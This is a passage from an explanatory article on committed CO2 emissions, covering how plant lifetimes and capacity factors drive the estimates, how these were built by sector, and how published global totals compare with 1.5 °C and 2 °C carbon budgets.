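| Assumed lifetime | Committed emissions | Realised by age 12 | Remaining at age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 125 Mt | 50 Mt | 75 Mt |
| 40 years | 167 Mt | 50 Mt | 117 Mt |
| 50 years | 209 Mt | 50 Mt | 159 Mt |

Shortening the assumed life by a quarter, from 40 years to 30, lowers the remaining commitment by more than a third, because all 10 years come out of the 28 the plant has left. The effect is stronger for older plants. At age 28, the same change would cut the remaining commitment from 50 Mt to 8 Mt. For all the world's fossil-fuel power plants, Davis and Socolow's estimate of the remaining commitment is 38% lower with a 30-year life than with a 40-year life, and 43% higher with a 50-year life.

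A plant's committed emissions depend about as much on how hard it runs as on how long. Tong and colleagues found that adding five years to the life of power and industrial equipment increases committed emissions by roughly as much as raising its capacity factor by nine percentage points. In the example, five more years add 21 Mt, and raising the capacity factor to 62% for the remaining 28 years adds 20 Mt.

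Two studies can also agree on a plant's committed emissions but disagree about how the plant runs. Davis and Socolow found that coal plants built between 2000 and 2012 ran at only 44% of capacity on average but emitted 1.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which again gives 167 Mt per gigawatt over 40 years. The figure for gas plants was 83 Mt.

### From one plant to a fleet

The simplest way to estimate the remaining commitment of a fleet is to calculate it for each machine and add up the results. Bullock, Mason and colleagues (2020), in *Shipping and the Paris climate agreement*, did this for about 11,000 ships that call at European Union ports, using each ship's reported emissions for 2018 and the average scrapping age for ships of its type and size. They got higher commitments than earlier global studies, which had borrowed lifetimes from other kinds of transport, because the ships scrapped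 in 2018 were 28 years old on average.

If every generator is expected to last 40 years, a coal plant still running at 43 has a negative remaining commitment. Davis and Socolow avoided this by assuming that every generator over 40 closed immediately. They also calculated that if these generators ran for another five years, the world's remaining commitment from power plants would be about 2% higher.

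A more accurate method weights each age group by survival:

remaining commitment = sum over all ages a of n(a) × e(a) × r(a)

Here n(a) is the number of machines of age a, e(a) is what each of them emits in a year, and r(a) is the average number of further years that machines run once they have reached that age. If S(a) is the share of machines that survive to age a, then

r(a) = [S(a+1) + S(a+2) + S(a+3) + …] ÷ S(a)

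Suppose half of all coal plants close after 30 years and the other half after 50. The average life is 40 years, so both methods assign a new plant 40 years of emissions. But a plant still running at 35 will close at 50, so it has 15 years left, while the 40-year rule counts only five. If one plant from this mix opens every year, the fleet's remaining committed emissions are about 10% larger under the survival method than under the 40-year rule.

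The difference is greater for cars. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* (Smith, Forster and colleagues, 2019) uses a scrapping curve based on American cars, which last 15.6 years on average. On this curve, the chance that an owner scraps a car within the year rises from about 4% at age 10 to 25% at age 20. A 15-year-old car therefore lasts about four more years on average, whereas a fixed 15-year life would leave it none.

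Analysts can also follow a fleet's remaining commitment from year to year:

yearly change = commitments from new machines + additions for machines running past their expected life − emissions realised − commitments cancelled by early closure

Davis and Socolow divide the year's change in remaining commitment by the year's emissions and call the result the commitment ratio. If nobody builds anything and every machine closes on schedule, the ratio is −1. At zero, new machines add as much to the commitment as existing ones emit that year, and above zero the commitment is growing. Annual emissions alone can't show whether it is growing, because a new plant and one about to close may emit the same amount in a year.

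### Committed does not mean inevitable

Committed emissions are those that would follow if equipment ran for as long and as hard as such equipment usually has. Davis and Socolow warn that "'Committed' does not mean inevitable", and *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* (Cui, Hultman and colleagues, 2019) repeats the warning for coal.

This makes it a poor forecast. A forecast of a plant's emissions would have to account for the chance that a carbon tax, cheap solar power or a major breakdown will change how the plant runs. A forecast of world emissions would also include plants that nobody has built yet. Some studies do add emissions from proposed plants, but those emissions also depend on whether the plants are built.

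Actual emissions can be lower than the committed emissions estimate, since owners can close plants early or run them less. If the owner of the 12-year-old plant closed it tomorrow, the remaining 117 Mt would not be emitted. Emissions can also exceed the estimate if owners keep plants open longer than expected.

Past closures are only a weak test of the assumption that generators run for 40 years. For generators that started up between 1950 and 2012, Davis and Socolow subtracted about 1% from the committed emissions for early closures and added 2% for late ones. These corrections are small, but the generators that opened after 1972, which account for most of the commitments, were not yet 40 years old in 2012 and so could not have closed late. Davis and Socolow also chose the 40-year lifetime after looking at retirement records in the same database.

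### Warming, budgets, construction and fuel reserves

Climate scientists use the similar phrase "committed warming", often for the further warming that would occur if all emissions stopped at once. This warming depends on the oceans, the carbon cycle and the loss of air pollution that reflects sunlight, not on decisions about power plants. Smith and colleagues compared it with the warming that existing equipment would cause. In their simple climate model, peak warming exceeded 1.5 °C in 9% of runs if all emissions stopped at the end of 2018, and in 36% if owners used existing equipment for its normal life and then replaced it with clean equipment. Most of the risk in the second case therefore came from emissions that people could still have prevented.

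Some researchers use a third meaning, the warming that would follow if the composition of the atmosphere stayed as it is today. Temperatures would then keep rising for a long time, but Smith and colleagues point out that keeping the composition constant would require continued emissions. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the oceans' slow response makes a great deal of future warming unavoidable, though it has led people to believe this.

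The remaining commitment of existing equipment and the carbon budget for a temperature limit are estimated independently. Dividing the first by the second is useful, but the result has the uncertainty of both. Bullock and colleagues estimate that the remaining commitment of their ships is between 85% and 212% of the ships' share of the 1.5 °C budget. The high figure is two and a half times the low one, and the largest global budget they used (700 Gt, for a 33% chance) is two and a half times the smallest (280 Gt, for a 66% chance). The range therefore reflects the choice of odds more than uncertainty about the ships. They also had to assume that shipping's share of the budget equals its share of current emissions, because governments have never agreed on what its share should be.

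Estimates of committed emissions usually count only the CO2 from operating equipment, according to the IPCC's 2022 review in *AR6 WGIII Chapter 02*. They leave out the CO2 from making the steel and cement for a power plant. This doesn't change the remaining commitment for an existing plant, because those emissions occurred before it opened. Tong and colleagues also exclude the CO2 from extracting and transporting fuel, which continues while the plant runs, so their figures are too low by that amount.

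The carbon in developed coal mines and oil and gas fields is a different measure of the same future emissions. Coal that a mine will supply to a power plant is included in estimates of both what the mine will produce and what the plant will burn, so adding the two would count it twice. One measure can also change without the other. When a plant closes, its remaining committed emissions drop out of the plant estimate, but the mine may sell the coal to another buyer.

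### Equipment that does not fit the formula

Some plants stay open mainly as a reserve for times when demand is high or there is little wind. Suppose the owner of the example plant moves it into reserve at age 30, and it then runs for only 5% of the year. It would emit 4 Mt over the next ten years, whereas the formula with the old capacity factor gives 42 Mt. Even in 20 years of reserve, it would emit less than it used to in two. A plant can therefore stay open for a long time and emit little, and the rarely used plants that contracts keep open in Pakistan commit rather little CO2.

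The same simplification causes the opposite error for past emissions. If a plant was already in reserve in 2009, Davis and Socolow's method assigns it low emissions for every year since it opened, including those when it ran full time. This understates its realised emissions but may give about the right figure for its remaining emissions.

A blast furnace's committed emissions depend on whether its life is taken to end at its next relining or when the plant closes. *Exploring techno-economic landscapes of abatement options for hard-to-electrify sectors* (2025) gives a typical life of 40 years for a steel plant, but its blast furnace needs a new heat-resistant lining every 15 to 20 years. A 14-year-old furnace that emits 4 Mt a year and needs relining in four years would have a remaining commitment of 104 Mt with a 40-year life, but only 16 Mt if the count stops at the relining.

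The shorter count is a better measure of what past investment has fixed, because the other 88 Mt can be emitted only if the owner invests again. But the longer count may better predict what the owner will do. *Modelling the transformation of energy-intensive industries based on site-specific investment decisions* (2024) simulated how European steelmakers would reinvest if a carbon price were the only climate policy. The simulated steelmakers spent €17 billion by 2030, including €9 billion on new blast furnaces. An analyst who uses the longer count should state that it assumes the owner will make a similar investment.

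Heating raises the same problem on a longer timescale. If a gas boiler emits 2 tonnes a year and has eight years left, its committed emissions are 16 tonnes. If the house stands for another 60 years and always burns gas at that rate, the total is 120 tonnes. Only 16 of those tonnes come from the existing boiler. The other 104 depend on future purchases, which the house will influence but not determine, so they are better described as lock-in than as committed emissions.

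The data are also much worse for buildings and factories than for power plants. Smith and colleagues found no robust lifetimes for the sources of about 15% of world CO2 emissions, including homes and services, so they assumed that these emissions would decline at the same rate as those from power plants. They based their lifetimes for all of industry on an estimate for cement kilns.

A used car disappears from a country's records when it is exported. Suppose a dealer exports a 12-year-old car that emits 2 tonnes a year, and it runs for eight more years abroad. The exporting country's account will show no remaining commitment, although the car will emit another 16 tonnes. Global estimates may also omit these emissions if researchers use national registrations to estimate car lifetimes and treat exported cars as scrapped. The importing country's account should include the remaining commitment,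 based on how long cars last there.

Carbon capture can cut a plant's remaining emissions without shortening its life. If the 12-year-old coal plant is fitted at age 15 with equipment that captures 90% of its CO2, and still runs to 40, it will emit 12.5 Mt before the change and 10.4 Mt after it. Its remaining commitment falls from 117 to 23 Mt. In practice it would fall by less, because capturing CO2 takes energy and the plant would have to burn more coal to deliver the same electricity. Estimates should also include the reduction only if someone is actually going to install the equipment. Tong and colleagues expected such conversions to be extremely expensive, and in early 2019 less than 1 gigawatt of American coal and gas capacity had carbon capture.

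Shipowners have cheaper ways to reduce committed emissions than scrapping ships. Bullock and colleagues considered slower sailing, more efficient operation and conversion to cleaner fuels. They found that ships calling at European Union ports could still stay within their 1.5 °C budget if shipowners applied these measures comprehensively in the 2020s and rapidly brought zero-carbon ships into service from 2030.

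### When gas replaces coal

The accounts are most informative where annual emissions are falling. *Committed Emissions of the U.S. Power Sector, 2000–2018* (Shearer, Tong and colleagues, 2020) applied them to the American shift from coal to gas. Between 2000 and 2018, the annual emissions of American power plants fell by 24%, but their remaining commitment fell by only 12%, from 49 to 43 Gt. Coal's share of that commitment fell from 40 to 17 Gt, while gas's share rose from 9 to 26 Gt.

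The reason is the age of the plants. Most of the coal capacity that closed was at least 50 years old, the lifetime that Shearer and colleagues assumed, so closing it cancelled hardly any remaining commitment. The new gas plants had their full lifetimes left to run. If nobody had built a fossil-fuel plant after 2000, the remaining commitment in 2018 would have been only 14 Gt.

Suppose the example coal plant closes on schedule at age 40, and a new gas plant takes over its output at half the CO2 per megawatt-hour. Annual emissions fall from 4.2 to 2.1 Mt. But the remaining commitment rises from zero to 84 Mt, because the coal plant had no years left in the accounts and the gas plant adds 40 years at 2.1 Mt a year.

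Whether this switch helps the climate depends on what would otherwise have happened. If a new coal plant would have replaced the old one, choosing gas saves 84 Mt. If the old plant would have run for ten more years before wind and solar replaced it, it would have emitted another 42 Mt, and the gas plant will emit twice as much. If the old plant would have run for 20 more years, emissions are the same either way. Commitment accounts cannot establish which alternative is realistic, but they include the gas plant's emissions in later years, which a comparison of annual figures misses.

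The American figures also depend on how much the plants run. Shearer and colleagues assumed coal plants and the larger, more efficient gas plants have a capacity factor of 60%. When they varied lifetimes and capacity factors by half in either direction, the remaining commitment in 2018 ranged from 5 to 140 Gt. They suggest the plants could instead run at about 30%, as a backup for wind and solar power. By the formula, this would halve the plants' remaining commitment without closing any of them.

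The figures above cover only CO2. Natural gas is mostly methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas, and some of it escapes between the well and the power plant. Shearer and colleagues converted these leaks, along with methane from coal production, into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over 100 years. If 1% of the gas leaks, the remaining commitment fell by 5 Gt of CO2 equivalent between 2000 and 2018, instead of 6 Gt. At 2% it fell by 2 Gt, and at 3% it did not fall. The US Environmental Protection Agency put leakage at about 1.4%, but several studies suggest that the true rate is higher.

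The conversion does not show that warming from CO2 lasts much longer than warming from methane. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so most of the warming from a gas plant's leaks would fade in the decades after the plant closed, while the warming from its CO2 would remain. Gas companies can also repair leaking wells and pipelines while the plant keeps running, so this part of the commitment is easier to reduce than the plant's CO2 emissions.

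## How much existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings are estimated to commit

To estimate a world total, researchers have to extend their accounts of American power plants to every furnace, lorry, ship and kitchen stove, most of which nobody has listed. The published totals therefore combine good records of power plants with rougher assumptions about everything else. Their central estimates range from about 500 to 700 Gt of CO2, or around 20 years of the world's energy emissions.

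### The estimates from 2010 to 2022

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) made the first estimate in *Future CO2 emissions and climate change from existing energy infrastructure*. They calculated that the equipment in use in 2009 would emit another 496 Gt of CO2 (range 282 to 701 Gt), including 224 Gt from power plants.

Davis and Socolow later estimated committed emissions from power plants alone at 307 Gt as of 2012, assuming that every plant runs for 40 years. The estimate was 192 Gt with 30-year lifetimes and 439 Gt with 50-year lifetimes. New construction explains much of the increase from the 2010 study, and longer assumed lifetimes explain some of the rest. The 2010 study had assumed 39 years for coal plants, 36 for gas and 34 for oil. Judging by Davis and Socolow's results for different lifetimes, using 40 years for all plants adds nearly 25 Gt.

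Two further estimates are for the end of 2016. In *Reports of coal's terminal decline may be exaggerated*, Edenhofer, Steckel and colleagues (2018) estimated that coal plants already running committed about 190 Gt, and that those planned or under construction would add another 150 Gt if all were completed. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate covering all power plants, with 300 Gt from those in operation and 271 Gt from those planned or under construction.

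Smith and colleagues covered all sectors, and their central estimate for equipment in use at the end of 2018 was 715 Gt. Tong and colleagues estimated 658 Gt for the same date, plus another 188 Gt if developers built every power plant then proposed. Estimates for proposed plants are the least stable part of these accounts. Tong and colleagues attributed only 97 Gt to proposed coal plants, about a third less than Edenhofer and colleagues had two years earlier, because developers had cancelled so many projects.

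The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation estimated committed emissions at 660 Gt for existing equipment and 850 Gt with planned power plants included. These figures match Tong and colleagues' 658 and 846 Gt after rounding, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

| Estimate | Equipment counted | Date | Central estimate (Gt) | Range (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Caldeira and Matthews | all sectors | 2009 | 496 | 282–701 |
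| Davis and Socolow | power plants | 2012 | 307 | 192–439 |
| Edenhofer and colleagues | coal power plants | 2016 | 190 | not comparable |
| Smith and colleagues | all sectors | 2018 | 715 | 546–909 |
| Tong and colleagues | all sectors | 2018 | 658 | 226–1,479 |
| IPCC | all sectors | 2018 | 660 | 460–890 |

Tong and colleagues' range is the widest because they tested the most extreme assumptions. Davis and Socolow only lengthened or shortened lifetimes by ten years. Tong and colleagues varied the lifetimes of power plants and factories from 20 to 60 years and, at the same time, their capacity factors from 20% to 80%. They held other sectors at about 139 Gt, so the low end of 226 Gt leaves only 87 Gt for all the world's power plants and factories, compared with about 520 Gt in the central case. Tong and colleagues doubted that owners could recover their costs on plants that ran so little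 for so short a time.

Their finding that five extra years of operation, with plants running as much as usual, adds 70 to 100 Gt is a more useful guide. If the assumed lifetime is wrong by a decade, the total is wrong by roughly 140 to 200 Gt. Nobody has estimated how likely the true figure is to fall within any of the ranges in the table.

### How Tong and colleagues built their total

| Sector | Remaining commitment (Gt) | Share | Main data | Main assumption |
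|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 358 | 54% | individual generators | 40-year life |
| Industry | 162 | 25% | Chinese kilns and furnaces; national emissions elsewhere | outside China, same ages as the region's power plants |
| Transport | 64 | 10% | vehicle sales in 40 countries and regions | American and Chinese scrapping rates apply elsewhere |
| Homes | 42 | 6% | national emissions | same ages and lifetimes as the region's power plants |
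| Commercial buildings | 18 | 3% | national emissions | as for homes |
| Farming, fishing and other | 14 | 2% | national emissions | as for homes |

The electricity figure has the firmest basis. Tong and colleagues combined a Chinese database with a commercial one for other countries, covering generators that were running or had closed by the end of 2018. The closed coal units had lasted 36 years on average, the gas units 37 and the oil units 34. Tong and colleagues rounded these averages up to a 40-year lifetime for every unit. Rounding up is partly justified because an average of closed plants leaves out the old ones that are still running. They assumed that plants already past 40 would close at random times within the next five years, whereas Davis and Socolow had assumed they would close at once.

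Their electricity sector also includes heating plants, oil refineries and the generators that factories run for themselves. The 358 Gt is therefore not directly comparable with the 300 Gt for power plants in 2016, and the difference between them is a poor measure of growth.

For industry, the Chinese environment ministry supplied the ages of individual cement kilns and blast furnaces. This improved the estimate because China produced about 47% of the world's industrial CO2. For other countries, Tong and colleagues had only national emissions, so they assumed that factories were as old as the power plants around them. In China, where they could check this assumption, the ages were similar. But China built its factories and power plants in the same few decades, so the result is weaker evidence for Europe or the United States. The ministry's raw data are unpublished, which makes this part of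 the estimate hard to reproduce.

China accounted for 270 Gt, or 41% of the world total. India and the United States had 57 Gt each, and the European Union 49 Gt. The age of the equipment explains much of the difference. Chinese coal plants were 11 years old on average and American ones almost 40. Assuming a 40-year life, a typical Chinese plant had 29 years left and a typical American one had hardly any. The world total therefore depends heavily on how long Chinese plants will last, and there is little evidence about that because 79% of China's fossil-fuel capacity was built after 2004.

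### Why vehicles weigh little

Factories and road vehicles emitted nearly the same amount in 2018, 6.2 and 5.9 Gt. Yet industry's remaining commitment was 162 Gt, while that of all transport, ships and aircraft included, was 64 Gt. The reason is that vehicles wear out sooner. If a fleet keeps a constant size and its ages are evenly spread, the average machine is halfway through its life, and

remaining commitment ≈ annual emissions × lifetime ÷ 2

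This gives 7.5 years' worth of emissions for vehicles that last 15 years and 20 years' worth for factories that last 40. Tong and colleagues' figure for industry is higher, at 26 years' worth, because so many factories were new.

A sector with small committed emissions can still emit a lot in the future. If road traffic continued to emit 5.9 Gt a year, it would total 189 Gt between 2019 and 2050. Vehicles already on the road in 2018 could account for at most 64 Gt of that. Most of the rest would come from vehicles not yet bought, which leaves buyers and governments much more room to change the outcome than with power plants.

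The transport figure is probably somewhat low, because Tong and colleagues assumed that ships and aircraft have the same ages and lifetimes as road vehicles. Smith and colleagues gave both an average life of 26 years, and Bullock and colleagues found that ships last about that long or longer. In Smith and colleagues' data, transport produced 24% of the world's CO2 in 2015, and ships and aircraft produced 22% of that. By the formula above, giving ships and aircraft a life of 27 years instead of 15 would add about 10 Gt, which is a sixth of the transport figure but a small part of the 658 Gt total.

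Smith and colleagues had weaker data on road vehicles. They inferred the ages of cars from the 3% annual growth in world production and treated lorries and buses as though they were cars. At their fastest and slowest scrapping rates, cars lasted an average of 12.7 and 18 years, respectively.

### Why the buildings figure is the weakest

The 42 Gt for homes and 18 Gt for commercial buildings cover fuel burned on the premises, mostly for heating, hot water and cooking. Emissions from generating the electricity that buildings use are counted under the power sector. Tong and colleagues had no records of individual boilers or stoves in any country, so they took each country's emissions from these buildings and assumed that the equipment was as old, and would last as long, as the power plants in the same region. They describe this as the least supported assumption in their method.

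Assuming that boilers last as long as power plants is odd, because they usually last no more than half as long. When Tong and colleagues tested a 20-year life, committed emissions from homes, commercial buildings, farming and other remaining sources fell from 74 to 29 Gt; with a 60-year life, they rose to 135 Gt. The lower estimate seems more realistic for the equipment itself. None of the three figures measures the lock-in that leads owners to replace one gas boiler with another.

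The uncertainty matters a good deal for anyone planning to replace heating systems, but much less for the world total, which rises only from 613 to 719 Gt as the assumed lifetime increases from 20 to 60 years. Smith and colleagues' estimate does not provide a check, because they also used power plants as a proxy for this sector.

Newer research on buildings has mostly projected total future emissions, not just those committed by existing buildings. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial building decarbonization across countries*, projected emissions from offices, shops and other commercial buildings in 16 countries up to 2060. They multiplied each country's population by its service-sector output per person, the floor area needed per unit of that output, the energy used per unit of floor area, and the CO2 emitted per unit of energy. They repeated the calculation 100,000 times for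 each country with randomly varied inputs.

If existing policies continue, China's emissions from these buildings would peak at about 1,150 Mt a year around 2033, give or take five years. For the United States, Tang and colleagues report a "lock-in level" of about 470 Mt a year. Despite the name, this is a projection of annual emissions, including those from buildings and equipment that do not yet exist. At that rate, the United States alone would emit 18 Gt in 38 years, as much as Tong and colleagues estimated for the existing equipment in all the world's commercial buildings.

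Their projection is more helpful for showing what could change. With stronger policies, the 16 countries together could emit 1,123 Mt less in 2060 than under existing policies. Cleaner energy accounts for the largest part of this reduction in most of the countries. Using less energy per square metre would save 52 Mt in China and 32 Mt in the United States. The emissions of a commercial building still standing in 2060 will therefore depend largely on where its energy comes from, which its owner only partly controls.

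### How similar arithmetic gave opposite headlines

Davis, Caldeira and Matthews calculated that the 496 Gt they had estimated would bring warming to about 1.3 °C, well below the 2 °C limit governments were then discussing. The three concluded that the sources of the most threatening emissions had yet to be built. Nine years later Tong and colleagues, including Davis and Caldeira, found that existing equipment would emit more than the 1.5 °C carbon budget.

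In the meantime, the world had added equipment and used up part of the carbon budget, and governments had adopted a stricter limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which commits them to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Comparing both stocks of equipment with the same budgets shows the effect of each change more clearly.

Tong and colleagues used the IPCC's 2018 budgets, which count emissions from the start of that year and allow 420 to 580 Gt for 1.5 °C and 1,170 to 1,500 Gt for 2 °C. The lower figure in each range gives a 66% chance of staying within the limit, and the higher figure gives a 50% chance. The world emitted about 40 Gt a year from 2010 through 2017, so budgets counted from the start of 2010 would have been about 320 Gt larger.

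| Budget | Share used by the 2009 stock (496 Gt) | Share used by the 2018 stock (658 Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, from 2010 (1,490–1,820 Gt) | 27–33% | 36–44% |
| 2 °C, from 2018 (1,170–1,500 Gt) | 33–42% | 44–56% |
| 1.5 °C, from 2010 (740–900 Gt) | 55–67% | 73–89% |
| 1.5 °C, from 2018 (420–580 Gt) | 86–118% | 113–157% |

The new headline depended on using the stricter 1.5 °C limit, since emissions from the equipment of 2018 would have used only about half of the remaining 2 °C budget. But the stricter limit alone does not explain the headline, because emissions from the equipment of 2009 would have fitted within a 1.5 °C budget counted from 2010.

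Of the other two changes, the emissions of those eight years mattered more than the growth in equipment. They used up 320 Gt of the budget, while committed emissions from existing equipment rose by 162 Gt. Without that rise, committed emissions would still have exceeded the budget for a 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, but not the budget for a 50% chance.

The excess in 2018 was larger than the table shows. The budgets start at the beginning of 2018 but the estimate for existing equipment starts at the end, so the comparison leaves out the roughly 40 Gt emitted that year. The budgets also have to cover CO2 from deforestation, which the 658 Gt excludes.

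Tong and colleagues expressed the same comparison as a rate of decline. If emissions fall smoothly from their present level towards zero, then approximately

annual rate of decline = 2 × current annual emissions ÷ total future emissions

Energy emissions were 32.7 Gt in 2018, so a total of 658 Gt implies a decline of about 10% a year if nobody built or bought anything more that emits CO2 and existing equipment ran its usual course. Meeting the 2 °C budgets required a decline of about 5% a year, and meeting the 1.5 °C budgets required about 13%. Even with a worldwide ban on new emitting equipment, owners would have had to close power plants and factories before they were 25 years old, or run them at less than 30% of capacity, to meet the 1.5 °C budgets.

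The two headlines are less contradictory than they look, because Tong and colleagues also concluded that how far warming exceeds the Paris limits depends largely on infrastructure not yet built, much as Davis and his co-authors had written in 2010.

The size of the budget had also been in dispute. In early 2018, Edenhofer and colleagues used a 1.5 °C budget of about 113 Gt, with an uncertainty almost as large in either direction. Emissions from planned coal plants alone would have exceeded that budget, and emissions from the equipment in use in 2018 would have been nearly six times as large. Later that year, the IPCC put the budget at 420 to 580 Gt. The better estimate therefore had a larger effect than a decade of construction on how committed emissions compared with the budget.

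Since then the budget has mostly shrunk. *The atlas of unburnable oil for supply-side climate policies* gives a budget of 500 Gt from 2020 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The 1.5 °C budget is now 150 Gt, and *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, puts the 2 °C budget at 1,035 Gt.

The all-sector estimates stop at 2018, but they can still be used to calculate a minimum for today's committed emissions. If equipment in use in 2018 has run as usual, it has emitted at most about 32.7 Gt a year since then, or 262 Gt over the eight years to the end of 2026. At least 396 of the 658 Gt would then remain, minus any emissions owners have avoided by closing plants early. That is more than two and a half times the 1.5 °C budget and 38% of the 2 °C budget, not counting anything built since 2018.

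### The case that existing equipment left 1.5 °C within reach

Smith and colleagues estimated a larger total (715 Gt) than Tong and colleagues, but concluded that existing equipment did not commit the world to 1.5 °C of warming. They ran the emissions through 1,000 versions of a simple climate model instead of using a carbon budget. Each version had different values for factors such as the climate's sensitivity to CO2, and they kept the 310 or so that reproduced the warming observed up to 2018. In 64% of these, warming peaked below 1.5 °C.

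The result held for shorter and longer assumed lifetimes. More than two-thirds of the runs stayed below the limit when power plants lasted 30 years instead of 40, and more than half did when they lasted 50.

A rough calculation shows why this was plausible. At the IPCC's value of 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt, emissions of 715 Gt cause 0.32 °C of warming. Smith and colleagues started from 1.1 °C in 2018, so the total is 1.42 °C, which leaves 0.08 °C for everything else. Whether the world would have stayed below 1.5 °C therefore depended more on methane, nitrous oxide and the air pollution that reflects sunlight than on whether the total emitted was 658 or 715 Gt.

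The IPCC's budgets were smaller because they rested on scenarios in which farming and other activities go on emitting methane and nitrous oxide throughout the century, whereas in Smith and colleagues' scenarios these emissions eventually end. Tong and colleagues pointed out this difference, and added that Smith and colleagues' model warms less for each tonne of CO2 than the IPCC had assumed. They also reported that the choice of scenario for gases other than CO2 could move the 1.5 °C budget by 250 Gt either way, and that uncertainty about the climate's response to those gases could lower it by 400 Gt or raise it by 200 Gt. Existing equipment exceeded the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C by only 78 Gt, or about 120 Gt after correcting for the missing year, so the finding that it had exceeded this budget was not secure.

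Smith and colleagues also objected in principle to studies that compared power plants with a fixed share of the carbon budget, because the result depends on how much of the budget the researcher sets aside for cars, factories and other sources. The same problem applies, more weakly, to any comparison with a carbon budget. If cattle and rice fields use up some of the allowable warming, a power plant appears to exceed the limit partly because of decisions about food. Smith and colleagues' approach is better for the narrow question of how existing equipment alone would affect the climate.

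But their scenarios were very optimistic about other emissions. They assumed that deforestation stops within a year, because people determined to phase out fossil fuels would also protect forests. Livestock emissions end within three years, the time it would take to slaughter the animals now raised for meat. Emissions from fertiliser and rice fall steadily to zero by 2100. Different assumptions about farming changed the temperature in 2100 by −0.08 to +0.12 °C, as much as the margin in the rough calculation above. In reality, according to CSIRO, changes in land use, mainly deforestation, will still add about 5 Gt of CO2 in 2026.

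The model also left out some possible effects of warming that would release more carbon, such as thawing permafrost and forest dieback. Its results depended on how much air pollution now cools the planet, because closing power plants also removes their pollution. The stronger that cooling is, the more warming its loss adds. When the cooling was assumed to be weak, all the runs stayed below 1.5 °C.

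Smith and colleagues had warned that the conclusion would not hold indefinitely. When they delayed the phase-out until 2030 in their simulations, warming was about 0.25 °C higher in the median run, and more than half of the runs exceeded 1.5 °C even if power plants lasted only 30 years. More than two-thirds of the runs still stayed below 2 °C.

Emissions have not yet begun a lasting fall, and human-induced warming had reached 1.37 °C by 2025. Equipment that existed in 2018 has yet to emit 396 Gt, which would add about 0.18 °C and take warming past 1.5 °C unless a rapid fall in methane offsets it. Smith and colleagues were probably right about 2018, but their conclusion no longer holds for the 1.5 °C limit.

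### Counting from the mines and wells

Researchers can also estimate committed emissions from the fuel that companies are ready to extract. In *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C* (2022), Trout, Muttitt and colleagues made the first such estimate field by field and mine by mine. They used a commercial model of 25,000 oil and gas fields and compiled their own data on coal mines in the nine largest producing countries. They included projects under construction as well as those in operation, because companies had already committed money to them and governments had approved them.

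If companies extracted all of this fuel, burning it would release 936 Gt of CO2, counted from the start of 2018. Coal would account for 47% of this, oil for 35% and gas for 18%. To keep within the IPCC's 1.5 °C budget of 580 Gt, companies would have to leave almost 40% in the ground. Trout and colleagues found that developed reserves exceeded the budget even after they allowed for errors in the reserves data, different oil prices and uncertainty about the budget.

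*The atlas of unburnable oil for supply-side climate policies* puts the CO2 in all the world's fossil fuel resources at nearly 11,000 Gt, almost twelve times the amount in these fields and mines.

The 936 Gt is larger than Tong and colleagues' 658 Gt because a mine can outlast the power plants it supplies. The difference is roughly 245 Gt after allowing for the year between the two dates. If both estimates are right, at least that much of the fuel in developed fields and mines had no existing equipment to burn it in 2018. Its owners were counting on customers to build new power plants or buy new cars. This part of the commitment is weaker in that it would lapse if the customers chose something else, but it gives mining and oil companies a strong interest in what those customers choose.

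Oil Change International, the campaign group where Trout works, updated part of the count in its *Sky's Limit Data Update* (2023), which puts the total at 915 Gt from the start of 2023. Oil and gas account for 469 Gt of this, down from 488 Gt five years earlier, so new fields had replaced most of the reserves companies used up in between. Nearly 60% of the fuel would have to stay in the ground under a budget of 380 Gt for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, or 73% under a newer estimate of 250 Gt.

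The coal figure in that total is still from 2018, because nobody regularly compiles reserves for all the world's coal mines. Oil Change International argues that a large drop is unlikely, since at least 246 sizeable mines opened between 2018 and 2022. The argument is reasonable, but almost half of the 915 Gt depends on it. The oil and gas estimate does not depend on the coal figure, and it implies that burning the reserves in developed fields would have exceeded the 380 Gt budget by nearly a quarter even if all coal mining had stopped in 2023.

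## How fast new construction fixes future emissions

About half of the world's fossil-fuel generating capacity in 2018 had opened in the previous 14 years, so a large part of the 658 Gt of committed emissions remaining that year came from recent construction. Builders were still adding to that total.

### A year's construction against a year's emissions

One measure of speed compares what a year's new plants will emit over their lives with what all plants emit in that year:

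construction ratio = commitments from plants that open in a year ÷ that year's emissions from all plants

Davis and Socolow estimate that the fossil-fuel power plants that opened in 2012 were on course to emit about 19 Gt over their lives, while all the world's fossil-fuel plants emitted 14 Gt that year. This gives a construction ratio of 1.4. When few plants close early or late, the construction ratio equals the commitment ratio plus one. The remaining commitment then stays level if the construction ratio is 1, because new plants add as much to it as the fleet emits, and grows if the ratio is above 1.

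The 19 Gt figure is based on a 40-year plant life. With a 30-year life it would be about 14 Gt, the same as the year's emissions, so the new plants committed more than the fleet emitted only if they last longer than about 30 years.

Fast growth raises the ratio, and so do long lives. In a fleet that grows steadily by a share g each year, with machines that last L years,

construction ratio = gL ÷ (1 − exp(−gL))

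where exp is the exponential function.

| Yearly growth of the fleet | Ratio if machines last 15 years | Ratio if machines last 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.1 |

A country whose car fleet grows by 10% a year commits itself each year to about two years' worth of the fleet's emissions. If its power plants grow at the same rate, it commits itself to about four years' worth of theirs. A boom in power plant construction therefore does much more to fix later emissions than a boom in car sales.

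Davis and Socolow's figures imply that from 1991 to 2011 the ratio for power plants averaged 0.7 in the United States, 1.1 in the European Union, 2.2 in India and 4.1 in China. China's average matches the formula's result for 20 years of growth at 10%. The global ratio fell from 2.7 in 1971 to 1.4 in 1994, then rose to 1.8 in 2011. The remaining commitment of the world's power plants did not fall in any year between 1950 and 2012.

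### China's building boom

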